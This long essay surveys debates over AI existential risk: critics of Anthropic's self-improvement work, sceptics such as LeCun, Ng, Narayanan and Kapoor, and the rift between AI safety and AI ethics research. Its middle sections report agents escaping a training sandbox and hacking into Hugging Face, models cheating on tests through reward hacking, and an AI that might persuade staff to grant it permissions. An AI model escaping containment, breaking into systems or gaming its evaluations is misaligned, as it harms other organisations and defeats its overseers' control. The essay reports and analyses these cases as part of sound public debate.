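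The Future of Life Institute supported the statement the same day, and its leaders Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed it. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark accused Anthropic's executives of warning about extinction in public while boasting to investors that self-improvement was their competitive advantage. Aguirre wanted the company to stop its work on self-improvement immediately and push for laws forcing its competitors to stop too. The institute pointed to Anthropic's filing for the share sale, in which the company says it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

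The signatories have little in common beyond their opposition to Anthropic. Soares signed, but so did Geoffrey Irving and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who work on technical safety, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The list therefore doesn't show how many researchers think safety research will fail.

The filing is good evidence that Anthropic is pursuing what it warns about. It is harder to show that the company has falsely reassured anyone, because its warnings are public and alarming. An investor or official might still infer that a company this worried must have the problem under control. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute itself had ranked Anthropic first among AI companies for safety that summer, though with only a C+. That result is consistent with thinking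 that Anthropic is safer than its rivals but still not safe.

Anthropic had set out its position before the statement appeared. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". When the company called in June for a way to pause together, it promised to "help build systems that a credible slowdown or pause would require", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic and its critics therefore agree on much of the danger but disagree about whether Anthropic should stop before its competitors do.

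### Replies to the case for stopping

One reply is that safety researchers need capable models to work on. Wikipedia's *Anthropic* describes the company's purpose as studying the safety of AI systems "at the technological frontier". But needing access to capable models does not mean that the researchers' employer has to race to build the next one. During a halt, researchers would still have the existing models, which nobody fully understands. The reply is stronger against an indefinite halt than against the AI Futures Project's plan, under which researchers would keep getting new models to study.

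People at the labs also argue that if cautious researchers stay away, less cautious ones will make the decisions. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) grants that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but still thinks the strategy is deeply flawed. As CA23 reads it, Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead over competitors for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, far short of the decade the AI Futures Project wants.

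Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic employee, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the belief that careful developers should be in front can also weaken their caution, because it makes it easier to justify compromises on safety that keep the company ahead. Soares is less categorical than his book's title suggests. Posting as So8res (2026), he says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build the technology if you think you can do it more safely than others. He insists that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

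In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard the safety problem is. If the company's methods can solve it, running the work well and caring about the result may be enough. Otherwise, things look "rather grim for everyone", even with a careful company at the frontier.

The hardest objection to answer is that a halt may not be enforceable. The Future of Life Institute called for a voluntary pause in March 2023, with signatures from Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, but its *Statement* (2026) concedes that this call was "not heeded". A treaty would need inspectors, who could find large training runs fairly easily because they need huge data centres and specialised chips. But as methods become more efficient, developers can do more with fewer chips, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters. Yudkowsky and Soares set their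 threshold so low for this reason, and their treaty would therefore intrude on far more people than those at a handful of labs.

According to Samaa TV, Anthropic wants a system that would let developers check that others had slowed down and that nobody was racing ahead in secret. Until such a system exists, a government that stops has to trust its rivals. The AI Futures Project has proposed a plan that depends on the same kind of verification, but doubts that anyone will adopt it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen.

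## The view that extreme risks are remote or manageable by ordinary engineering

Many AI researchers see no need to halt AI development or make a special effort to prevent human extinction. Some think such work is premature because nobody can make a machine safe before there is a design for it. Others doubt that the methods behind today's models will ever produce a system autonomous enough to threaten humanity. Still others expect AI to become very powerful, but to spread slowly enough for institutions to govern it as they have governed electricity and the internet. A researcher can hold any one of these views without the rest, and recent events have weakened some more than others.

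### Machines that nobody has designed

In March 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that worrying about killer robots was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng allowed that intelligent robots might exist some day. People may also settle Mars and overcrowd it some day, but nobody can usefully plan for that now, because the remedy would depend on what the settlement was like.

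Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has made the same argument by comparing AI to aircraft. According to CoinGeek, he said that regulating AI would be like regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s, 15 years before the first jet flew. He called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until somebody has a design that can rival even a cat at learning. LeCun has also written that nobody "solves" safety once and for all for turbojets, cars or rockets, because engineers make machines reliable by refining them repeatedly. He thought that if people never worked out how to make intelligent machines safe, the worst outcome would be not deploying them.

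The main objection is that a finished design may come too late for engineers to make it safe. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939 and the first jet airliner entered service in 1952, so engineers had 13 years to prepare for passengers, and they kept learning from crashes after that. If AI systems take over the research that produces their successors, a workable design could lead to a dangerous machine within months.

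Some useful safety work can also be done before anyone knows how future systems will be designed. In the same year as Ng's remark, and years before language models cheated on tests, Amodei and colleagues correctly identified reward hacking as a problem. They had not found a solution, and much of the research on solutions had to wait for models that cheated. The argument that safety work is premature is therefore stronger against early attempts to solve problems than against early attempts to identify them.

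The objection that safety work is premature no longer applies to AI agents, because companies are running them and researchers can test them. LeCun can still call it premature to work on the very different machines he expects to come later.

Ng and LeCun now talk more about the motives of the people giving the warnings. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarises an August interview in which Ng accused a "handful" of large labs of exaggerating the risks to win regulation that protects their market position. In late March he had published a long thread on what he called the anti-AI coalition. *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (gu-log, 2026) describes the thread as an attempt to separate genuine concern from engineered fear. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that LeCun made a similar accusation in November,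 claiming that Amodei had been hyping the dangers for years so that governments would outlaw open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic says it never sought a ban.

Labs have a commercial interest in rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. That is a reason to check their warnings about extreme risks, but it doesn't show that the risks are small. Hinton and Bengio give similar warnings, and neither runs a frontier lab.

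### The limits of current methods

LeCun thinks that large language models are a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, though useful for other things. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he thinks they lack planning, reasoning, persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world. He proposes a different design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A system that tries to predict a video pixel by pixel wastes effort on unpredictable details, such as how every leaf on a tree will move. JEPA predicts an abstract representation of the scene that leaves those details out.

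LeCun is confident that engineers can make such systems about as safe as aeroplanes by giving them explicit objectives. CoinGeek reports that he would encode a "moral character" to govern their behaviour, much as laws and morality govern people. This approach is open to Russell's objection that fixing a powerful machine's objective in advance is dangerous. LeCun would need a way to detect errors in the moral character before the machine acted on them.

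Yann LeCun repeated his main claims in Seoul on 12 October 2026. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as calling an AI takeover science fiction and saying that present systems are too stupid to control humanity. He argued that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no machine will suddenly appear with superhuman powers. He also said AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development.

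Mathematics and coding are large exceptions. AI researchers spend much of their time on both, so an AI system would need these abilities most to help build a better one. An intruder also needs skill with software to break into a computer.

The claim that language models can't plan is out of date. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They objected that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Google had also not reported checking whether the agents copied existing code. They nonetheless accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. A system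 that couldn't plan, whatever LeCun means by planning, would be unlikely to do this.

He may still be right that these systems learn inefficiently and understand the physical world badly, but those weaknesses are a poor guide to how dangerous the systems are. Despite them, OpenAI's agents got out of a training environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

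LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, which he called leaky and "horribly designed". He considers the incidents totally preventable.

He could be right about the cause, and better sandboxes would help. But the agents found a way out of an environment built by one of the leading labs, and more capable agents will presumably be better at finding weaknesses. An agent that breaks into another company to do its task has also done something its makers did not want, which is roughly what Amodei and colleagues meant by "accident" in their 2016 paper.

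Safety research would still be needed even if LeCun were right that language models are a dead end. He now chairs the company AMI Labs and says the world needs an entirely new kind of AI system. If somebody builds one, much of what researchers have learned about controlling language models might not carry over. In particular, they might no longer be able to monitor a model by reading its written reasoning.

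### Five answers from the University of Washington

UW News' *Q&amp;A* (September 2026) asked five AI researchers at the University of Washington how alarming they found the break-ins by OpenAI's agents and similar ones by Anthropic's. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist, was somewhat alarmed that companies were running complex, interconnected systems with few standard safeguards and little auditing, but not about "an anthropomorphized runaway AI". She said the results would not surprise a security expert, but people were sensationalising them as AI risk. Aylin Caliskan similarly expects unforeseen exploits by default when a complex system has the tools to interact with other systems.

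Noah Smith said, "We've been told that the beast got out of the cage", but he wanted to know more about the cage. The incidents may show that the models have an important new capability without showing the broader risk that people infer from them. He pointed to a later analysis in which Anthropic itself found that the behaviour depended heavily on the model's tools and access and on the experimental setup.

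Ryan Calo, a law professor, was suspicious of the timing. He wondered whether OpenAI wanted its systems to look as scary as Anthropic's, and whether Hugging Face wanted to look relevant before Nvidia bought it. He had also argued, in an essay for Undark, that attention to a speculative risk of annihilation distracts from nearer harms. He still found the behaviour in the hacks concerning.

Chirag Shah partly agreed with the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, who thinks the big labs are creating a scare to distract from the problems AI already causes. He also agreed with Hinton that frontier models threaten security, and saw no contradiction between the two views. He thought the security problems could turn out to be more devastating than the existing ones, and worried that people might have no time to react to them or reverse them. That worry is the usual reply to LeCun's comparison with jets.

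The answers of five people at one university can't show how common these opinions are, but they do show that a researcher can reject talk of runaway machines and still want the labs to change how they work. Roesner and LeCun offer much the same diagnosis, poor security, but only Roesner is alarmed by it.

### AI as normal technology

The most developed version of this position is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to cover technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

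Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, making products with it, and the slow process by which people and organisations adapt. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use programming as an example. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Individuals then start making simple apps with the editor, and software becomes highly personalised only later. Each stage has its own speed limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it.

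Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society has many chances to shape what AI does, because its benefits and risks arise when people use it rather than when a company develops it. This argument does not require AI to stop improving. They write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view.

Some of their evidence for slow adoption is out of date. They reported that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. By the time they published the figure, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which chose the thinking model automatically and sharply increased its use without users having to learn anything. The example doesn't refute the theory, because reforming a hospital or an air traffic system is much harder than changing a product like ChatGPT.

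Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control an AI system without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, the controls they propose include auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, formal verification (proving mathematically that software meets its specification) and least privilege (giving a system only the access it needs for its task). An agent that sorts invoices, for example, does not need permission to pay them. With its access limited in this way, it could do little to pursue bad goals if it had them.

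This argument depends partly on claims about AI's limits. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interest. If they are wrong about persuasion, the controls they propose are less secure, because a system might persuade an employee to grant it a permission it lacks.

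### What happens inside the labs

The slow spread of AI through the economy gives little protection against a system that acts inside the lab that built it, because a lab can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". The figure deserves some caution, since Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

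The Hugging Face break-in is a more direct counterexample to the claim that risks arise when people put AI to use, because the harm did not depend on any customer adopting the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that auditing and least privilege are meant for this situation, and Roesner's account suggests that labs were neglecting such safeguards. If so, the break-in weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about when risks arise more than it weakens their recommendations.

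In 2025 they wrote that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, and conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved it. That claim is hard to defend now that Anthropic reports that AI completes about a quarter of its research and development with only high-level supervision. Narayanan has become more guarded. In a July keynote to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He took the possibility seriously but was not very worried about it.

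Narayanan gave his reasons in September, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI had taken over. The highest level of automation on the chart was still at 0%. Narayanan noted that many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, but they still need people, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects research to go the same way. AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, but people will still have to do the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to formalise.

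Narayanan wants to keep this human bottleneck because it gives people enough opportunities to oversee the process. "Full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves in a closed loop, could take that control away. He thinks regulators would do better to target this loop than to limit computing power or try to define superintelligence. His position is close to that of some people who want to slow AI development, although he thinks the danger is further off.

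If people are what slows a lab down, that bottleneck may not last, because a lab that is afraid of losing to a rival has a reason to take them out of the process. Narayanan also argues that self-improvement would not necessarily lead to superintelligence, because the limits on what AI can do lie mostly outside the system. Improving a model's design does not make regulators faster or customers more willing. These limits would slow down an AI that was trying to run an economy, but they would do less to stop one that was stealing data or copying itself to other computers, because neither requires anyone's cooperation.

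### Resilience, security and rules for particular uses

Kapoor and Narayanan concede a version of this point about human attackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before they cause harm with it. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the danger from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. They want governments to invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their proposals include:

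- using AI to look for security flaws in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and paying experts to report the flaws they find
- screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials
- asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers as a precedent. Fuzzers automatically test software for flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. They became a standard part of defence because defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. The early years of internet security were still painful, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to bring more trouble of that kind.

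Kapoor and Narayanan are much less hopeful about stopping dangerous AI from spreading. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent material. They estimate that public models are only a few months behind the best private ones. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, if defenders use that time.

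Another recommendation is to regulate particular uses of AI. Ng compares AI with electricity in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, where he calls fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". Governments have separate rules for wiring, kettles and power stations because a general rule for electricity would suit none of them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in medicine, malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation already discourage doctors from letting a chatbot make their decisions.

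Many of these sceptics therefore support work that counts as AI safety research on a broad definition. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors propose measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Two agents might each get nine tasks in ten right, but their failures are easier to guard against if they always occur on the same kind of task than if they occur at random. A Carnegie Mellon professor who specialises in AI security told CBS News (2026) that the risk of AI going rogue is "very real", but called the dire warnings misplaced. LeCun once used a comparison with jets to argue that it was too early for regulation, but in Seoul he said that AI development is safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards.

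Resilience works best against attacks that do limited damage, because defenders can recover and learn from them. It helps less if the first serious failure is irreversible. Resilience also needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for doing this well. The slowness of institutions, which they themselves describe, makes the problem worse. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful AI system may take just as long to adopt a defence against a dangerous one, while attackers can start using a new model on the day it comes out.

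## The view that the existential framing diverts attention from present harms

Many researchers who study the harm AI does today doubt that it will wipe out humanity, but their main complaint is that talk of extinction takes money, press coverage and political attention away from discrimination, surveillance and working conditions. They also think such talk flatters the companies it is supposed to restrain.

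The best-known proponents of this view are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. According to Time, Gebru lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team in 2020 after she refused to take her name off a paper about the biases of large language models, though Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

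Three days after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors on the disputed paper replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

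Gebru and colleagues argued in part that people who think of a language model as a mind that might turn on its makers are more likely to blame the model for the damage than to blame the company that chose to build and sell it. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them responsible for their products' output. They also wanted the people AI already affects to have a say, including immigrants at automated borders and workers traumatised by filtering the output of these systems.

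Bender and Hanna (2023), in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, added wrongful arrests and management software that underpays workers to the list of present harms. The journal Nature took a similar position in an editorial that summer. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes the journal as calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

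The argument combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that talk of extinction makes people, newspapers or legislatures give less attention to present harms. Testing this means comparing what they attend to now with what they would have attended to otherwise. The second is that the framing has drawn money away from present harms, and to support this a critic has to show that funders would otherwise have spent the money on them. The third is that the framing benefits AI companies, for instance by sparing them rules they would otherwise face.

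None of these claims depends on whether AI could cause extinction, since a real danger can still distract people from other dangers. But someone who considers extinction a serious possibility could agree that attention has shifted and think the shift was justified.

### Whether people worry less about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim on the public. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

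Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

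If talk of extinction crowds out other worries, people who read the existential headlines should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the difference between the two groups, with the p-value in brackets. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and adjusted the p-values upwards because so many tests will produce some false positives.

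| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential harm but did not consistently lower their concern about anything else, and in the first study they raised it. Only the 0.42-point fall in the second study fits the distraction hypothesis, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The third study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants also thought AI was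 more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

These experiments do not test the scarcity that worries Gebru and Bender. A person filling in a rating scale can rate every harm highly, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliament has limited time. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a much weaker treatment than three years of news coverage. The participants were members of the public, who do not award grants or write laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result is evidence against the claim that the existential framing simply distracts individuals, but that it leaves open how the framing affects funding, expertise and regulation.

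According to *Big bang, low bar*, discussion of existential risk had reached the White House and Downing Street by the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. This shows that existential risk gained attention, but not that other issues lost it. The House of Lords, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Researchers don't seem preoccupied with existential risk either, since a University College London survey found that few of them name it first.

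A better test of the claim about institutions would be to count hearings, bills and news stories about a present harm such as algorithmic discrimination before and after 2023, and then compare countries where the extinction debate was prominent with countries where it wasn't.

### Where the money goes

Gebru (2022) made the claim about resources in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, before ChatGPT became famous. She blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, for setting the agenda of AI research and starting a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

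Rich donors have backed the existential framing. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how the FTX Future Fund, financed by the then billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large sums in 2022 to effective altruists and to people who put the long-term future first. The fund dissolved after his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor.

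These gifts don't show that anyone diverted money from ethics research. Bankman-Fried was giving to causes he already believed in, and he seems unlikely to have paid for studies of wage theft otherwise. The claim is more plausible for public grants and university posts, because safety and ethics researchers can both compete for them.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, offer some evidence about grants from a survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviews with 17. They cite programmes run by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute that mainly sought technical work on alignment. They think describing grants this way discourages other researchers from applying. One interviewee said of a conference meant for both fields that "the safety groups have money and presence". Another, who reviews grant applications, had seen promising movement towards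 including research on AI's social effects.

Studies differ in cost as well as in funding. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a major grant and could not run a $300,000 study of how people work with AI. If studying people costs hundreds of times more than testing a model, splitting the money equally would still produce far more papers about models.

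Silva and Oduro counted about twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, although their count doesn't show who paid for them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the effect of funding as an open question, but suspect that money and lobbying may be the main causes of open hostility between the fields. The evidence so far shows that the safety field has generous backers, but not that ethics research would have more money without them.

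### Whose interests the framing serves

Bender thinks companies talk up what AI can do in order to attract investment. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes an interview in which she said that by "AI" they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". A warning that a product could end the world also signals to investors that the product is powerful. In May 2026 she told the BBC that companies were saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

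Andrew Ng thinks the big labs use fear to win regulation that smaller competitors can't afford to comply with. Bender and Gebru think the labs want the public to argue about imaginary machines instead of examining the labs' business practices. Both could be right, because a company might welcome rules about a catastrophe that may never happen and still resist having to disclose its training data.

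The lab leaders' signatures on the 2023 extinction statement are consistent with the accusation that warnings of extinction serve the labs' commercial interests, but also with sincere worry. The Future of Life Institute's letter is harder to reconcile with the accusation, because the pause it called for would have stopped the work that investors were paying for.

Lobbying records would be more informative than signatures. A critic could check which laws on discrimination, labour or copyright the companies opposed, and whether talk of extinction helped them succeed.

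### How separate the two fields are

The pause letter collected more than 30,000 signatures and drew much criticism from people who work on AI policy. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the result as a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people worried about AI's existing effects and those worried about its future powers. Several studies have since tried to determine how deep the division is.

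Ahmed and colleagues argue that the safety community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, which reinforce one another. In their opening example, a student joins a club that reads about superintelligence, takes a job at a technology company to reduce the risk, and spends evenings on the community's forums. People with this background now work in industry, universities and policy organisations, and bring their ideas with them.

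The study explains how a shared belief could spread with little testing. But it is a qualitative description, and the student is hypothetical. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the ethics community in depth, so their study can't show that safety researchers are more inward-looking than their critics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that hardly anyone has studied the ethics community in this way.

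Roytburg and Miller measured the separation through co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher and found that the best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58% of these chains.

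Roytburg and Miller conclude that the two fields depend on a handful of people to connect them. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, their measure of this dependence was still 52.9%. Most of the dependence therefore comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors, rather than from the divide between the fields.

The length of the chains is better evidence of separation. Chains of five steps or fewer linked 16.9% of the pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were random. The gap is real but not enormous. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had keywords from both fields across their work.

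Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of ethics papers never refer to AI safety, and 60% of safety papers never refer to AI ethics. Only 163 papers in their collection did more than mention the other field in passing. Of these, 72 put the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to combine them and 32 rejected the other field's approach.

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side (1.48% versus 0.34%). One would expect some of this difference from the distraction argument. A safety researcher can add a paragraph on fairness without giving anything up, but an ethicist who thinks safety research takes attention from real victims has to call it misguided.

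The two sides sound closer in conversation than they do in these papers. Bo and colleagues asked respondents to rate four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. Technical, social and governance researchers largely agreed on how serious each risk was, although governance researchers thought the risks were more imminent.

They disagreed more about methods. Researchers who study AI's social effects valued research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments, more than technical researchers did. Technical researchers also worked with other disciplines least often. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks, planned to "shoehorn in" the social questions while making the work look like an ordinary AI thesis.

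Bo and colleagues recruited participants mainly from a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the fields together. People who refuse to engage with the other field were unlikely to attend.

### What the word "safety" covers

Some of the hostility arises because defining AI safety as the prevention of extinction excludes researchers who study harms such as wrongful arrests.

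In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that the narrow meaning of "AI safety" misdescribes the research. They searched two databases of academic papers, followed the references from 11 influential works, and sorted the resulting 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as corrupted images that a system misclassifies. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that addressed existential risk directly. Most of the work resembled the engineering that keeps aircraft and nuclear plants reliable.

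Some researchers see three drawbacks in tying AI safety to extinction. Researchers who want safe systems but reject forecasts of extinction may feel excluded, the public may get a false idea of what the field does, and sceptics may resist useful precautions that they associate with those forecasts.

The search favoured a broad result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" matches much ordinary work on making classifiers accurate. They also left out the web forums and most of the preprints in which people argue about existential risk, and stopped searching on 1 November 2023. The review shows that peer-reviewed safety research is broad, but it can't show whether the people who speak for the field in public have equally broad concerns. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many of them do not.

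Broad definitions can also make agreement look greater than it is. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine learning researchers and found that 68% thought the field should give AI safety a higher priority. The survey described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following "the operator's intentions". People thinking of unreliable medical software or of superintelligence could both agree with that. An ethicist might hesitate, because the operator's intentions are sometimes harmful.

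Roytburg and Miller worry that governments are copying the split. They say that international reports on AI safety concentrate on control and extinction and largely neglect bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics ignores long-term catastrophe. The first claim is overstated because the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 has a section on bias. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects to both framings, arguing that even a list of immediate harms drawn up in rich countries does not adequately describe what AI could do in the global South.

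### Shared methods and shared causes

People who want the fields to cooperate reply that the same work can often serve both. Roytburg and Miller give the example of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. A safety researcher might use it to look for deception, and an auditor could use it to check whether a lending system relies on race. Ethics researchers have experience with design methods that involve the people a system affects, which could help safety researchers decide which human values a system should follow.

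Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields already overlap in work on values. Papers that combine them often start from a safety technique, such as training a model on people's preferences, and discuss whose preferences it should learn. About a fifth of the papers confined to one field dealt with robustness or resistance to attack, but none of the 59 papers that combined the fields did.

Present and future harms may also have common causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's systems can make other catastrophes more likely without becoming superintelligent. For example, governments might handle a nuclear crisis worse if synthetic media left them unable to tell real reports from fake ones. The paper proposes ways this could happen but does not estimate how likely they are.

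Competition is another shared cause. Gebru and colleagues say the profit motive drives the race to build larger models, and the lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" say that companies can't slow down alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that papers from both fields largely agree that racing undermines precautions.

Some remedies would therefore help with both kinds of harm. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, wants developers to be legally liable for the harm their systems cause. Supporters of the extinction statement have endorsed the idea because liability would give companies a reason to prevent both small and very large harms.

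This reply is strong where one law or method serves both purposes, but weaker for decisions about how people spend their time. A team that spends a year trying to stop a future superintelligence from deceiving its overseers can't spend that year on wrongful arrests, even if the two problems have much in common.

### Doubts about merging the fields

Bender does not accept that there was a single field to reunite. In a 2023 essay, she called talk of a "schism" ahistorical. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite the essay in their review as an example of researchers questioning whether the safety community contributes anything distinctive.

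Others fear that a merger would be unequal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour cooperation on particular problems, but they warn that people may use the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own priorities. Bo and colleagues describe a similar danger, "human-washing", in which researchers add human participants to a study to make it look valid but lack the skill or care to learn much from them. If safety groups do have more money, a joint field might keep their agenda and adopt the vocabulary of ethics.

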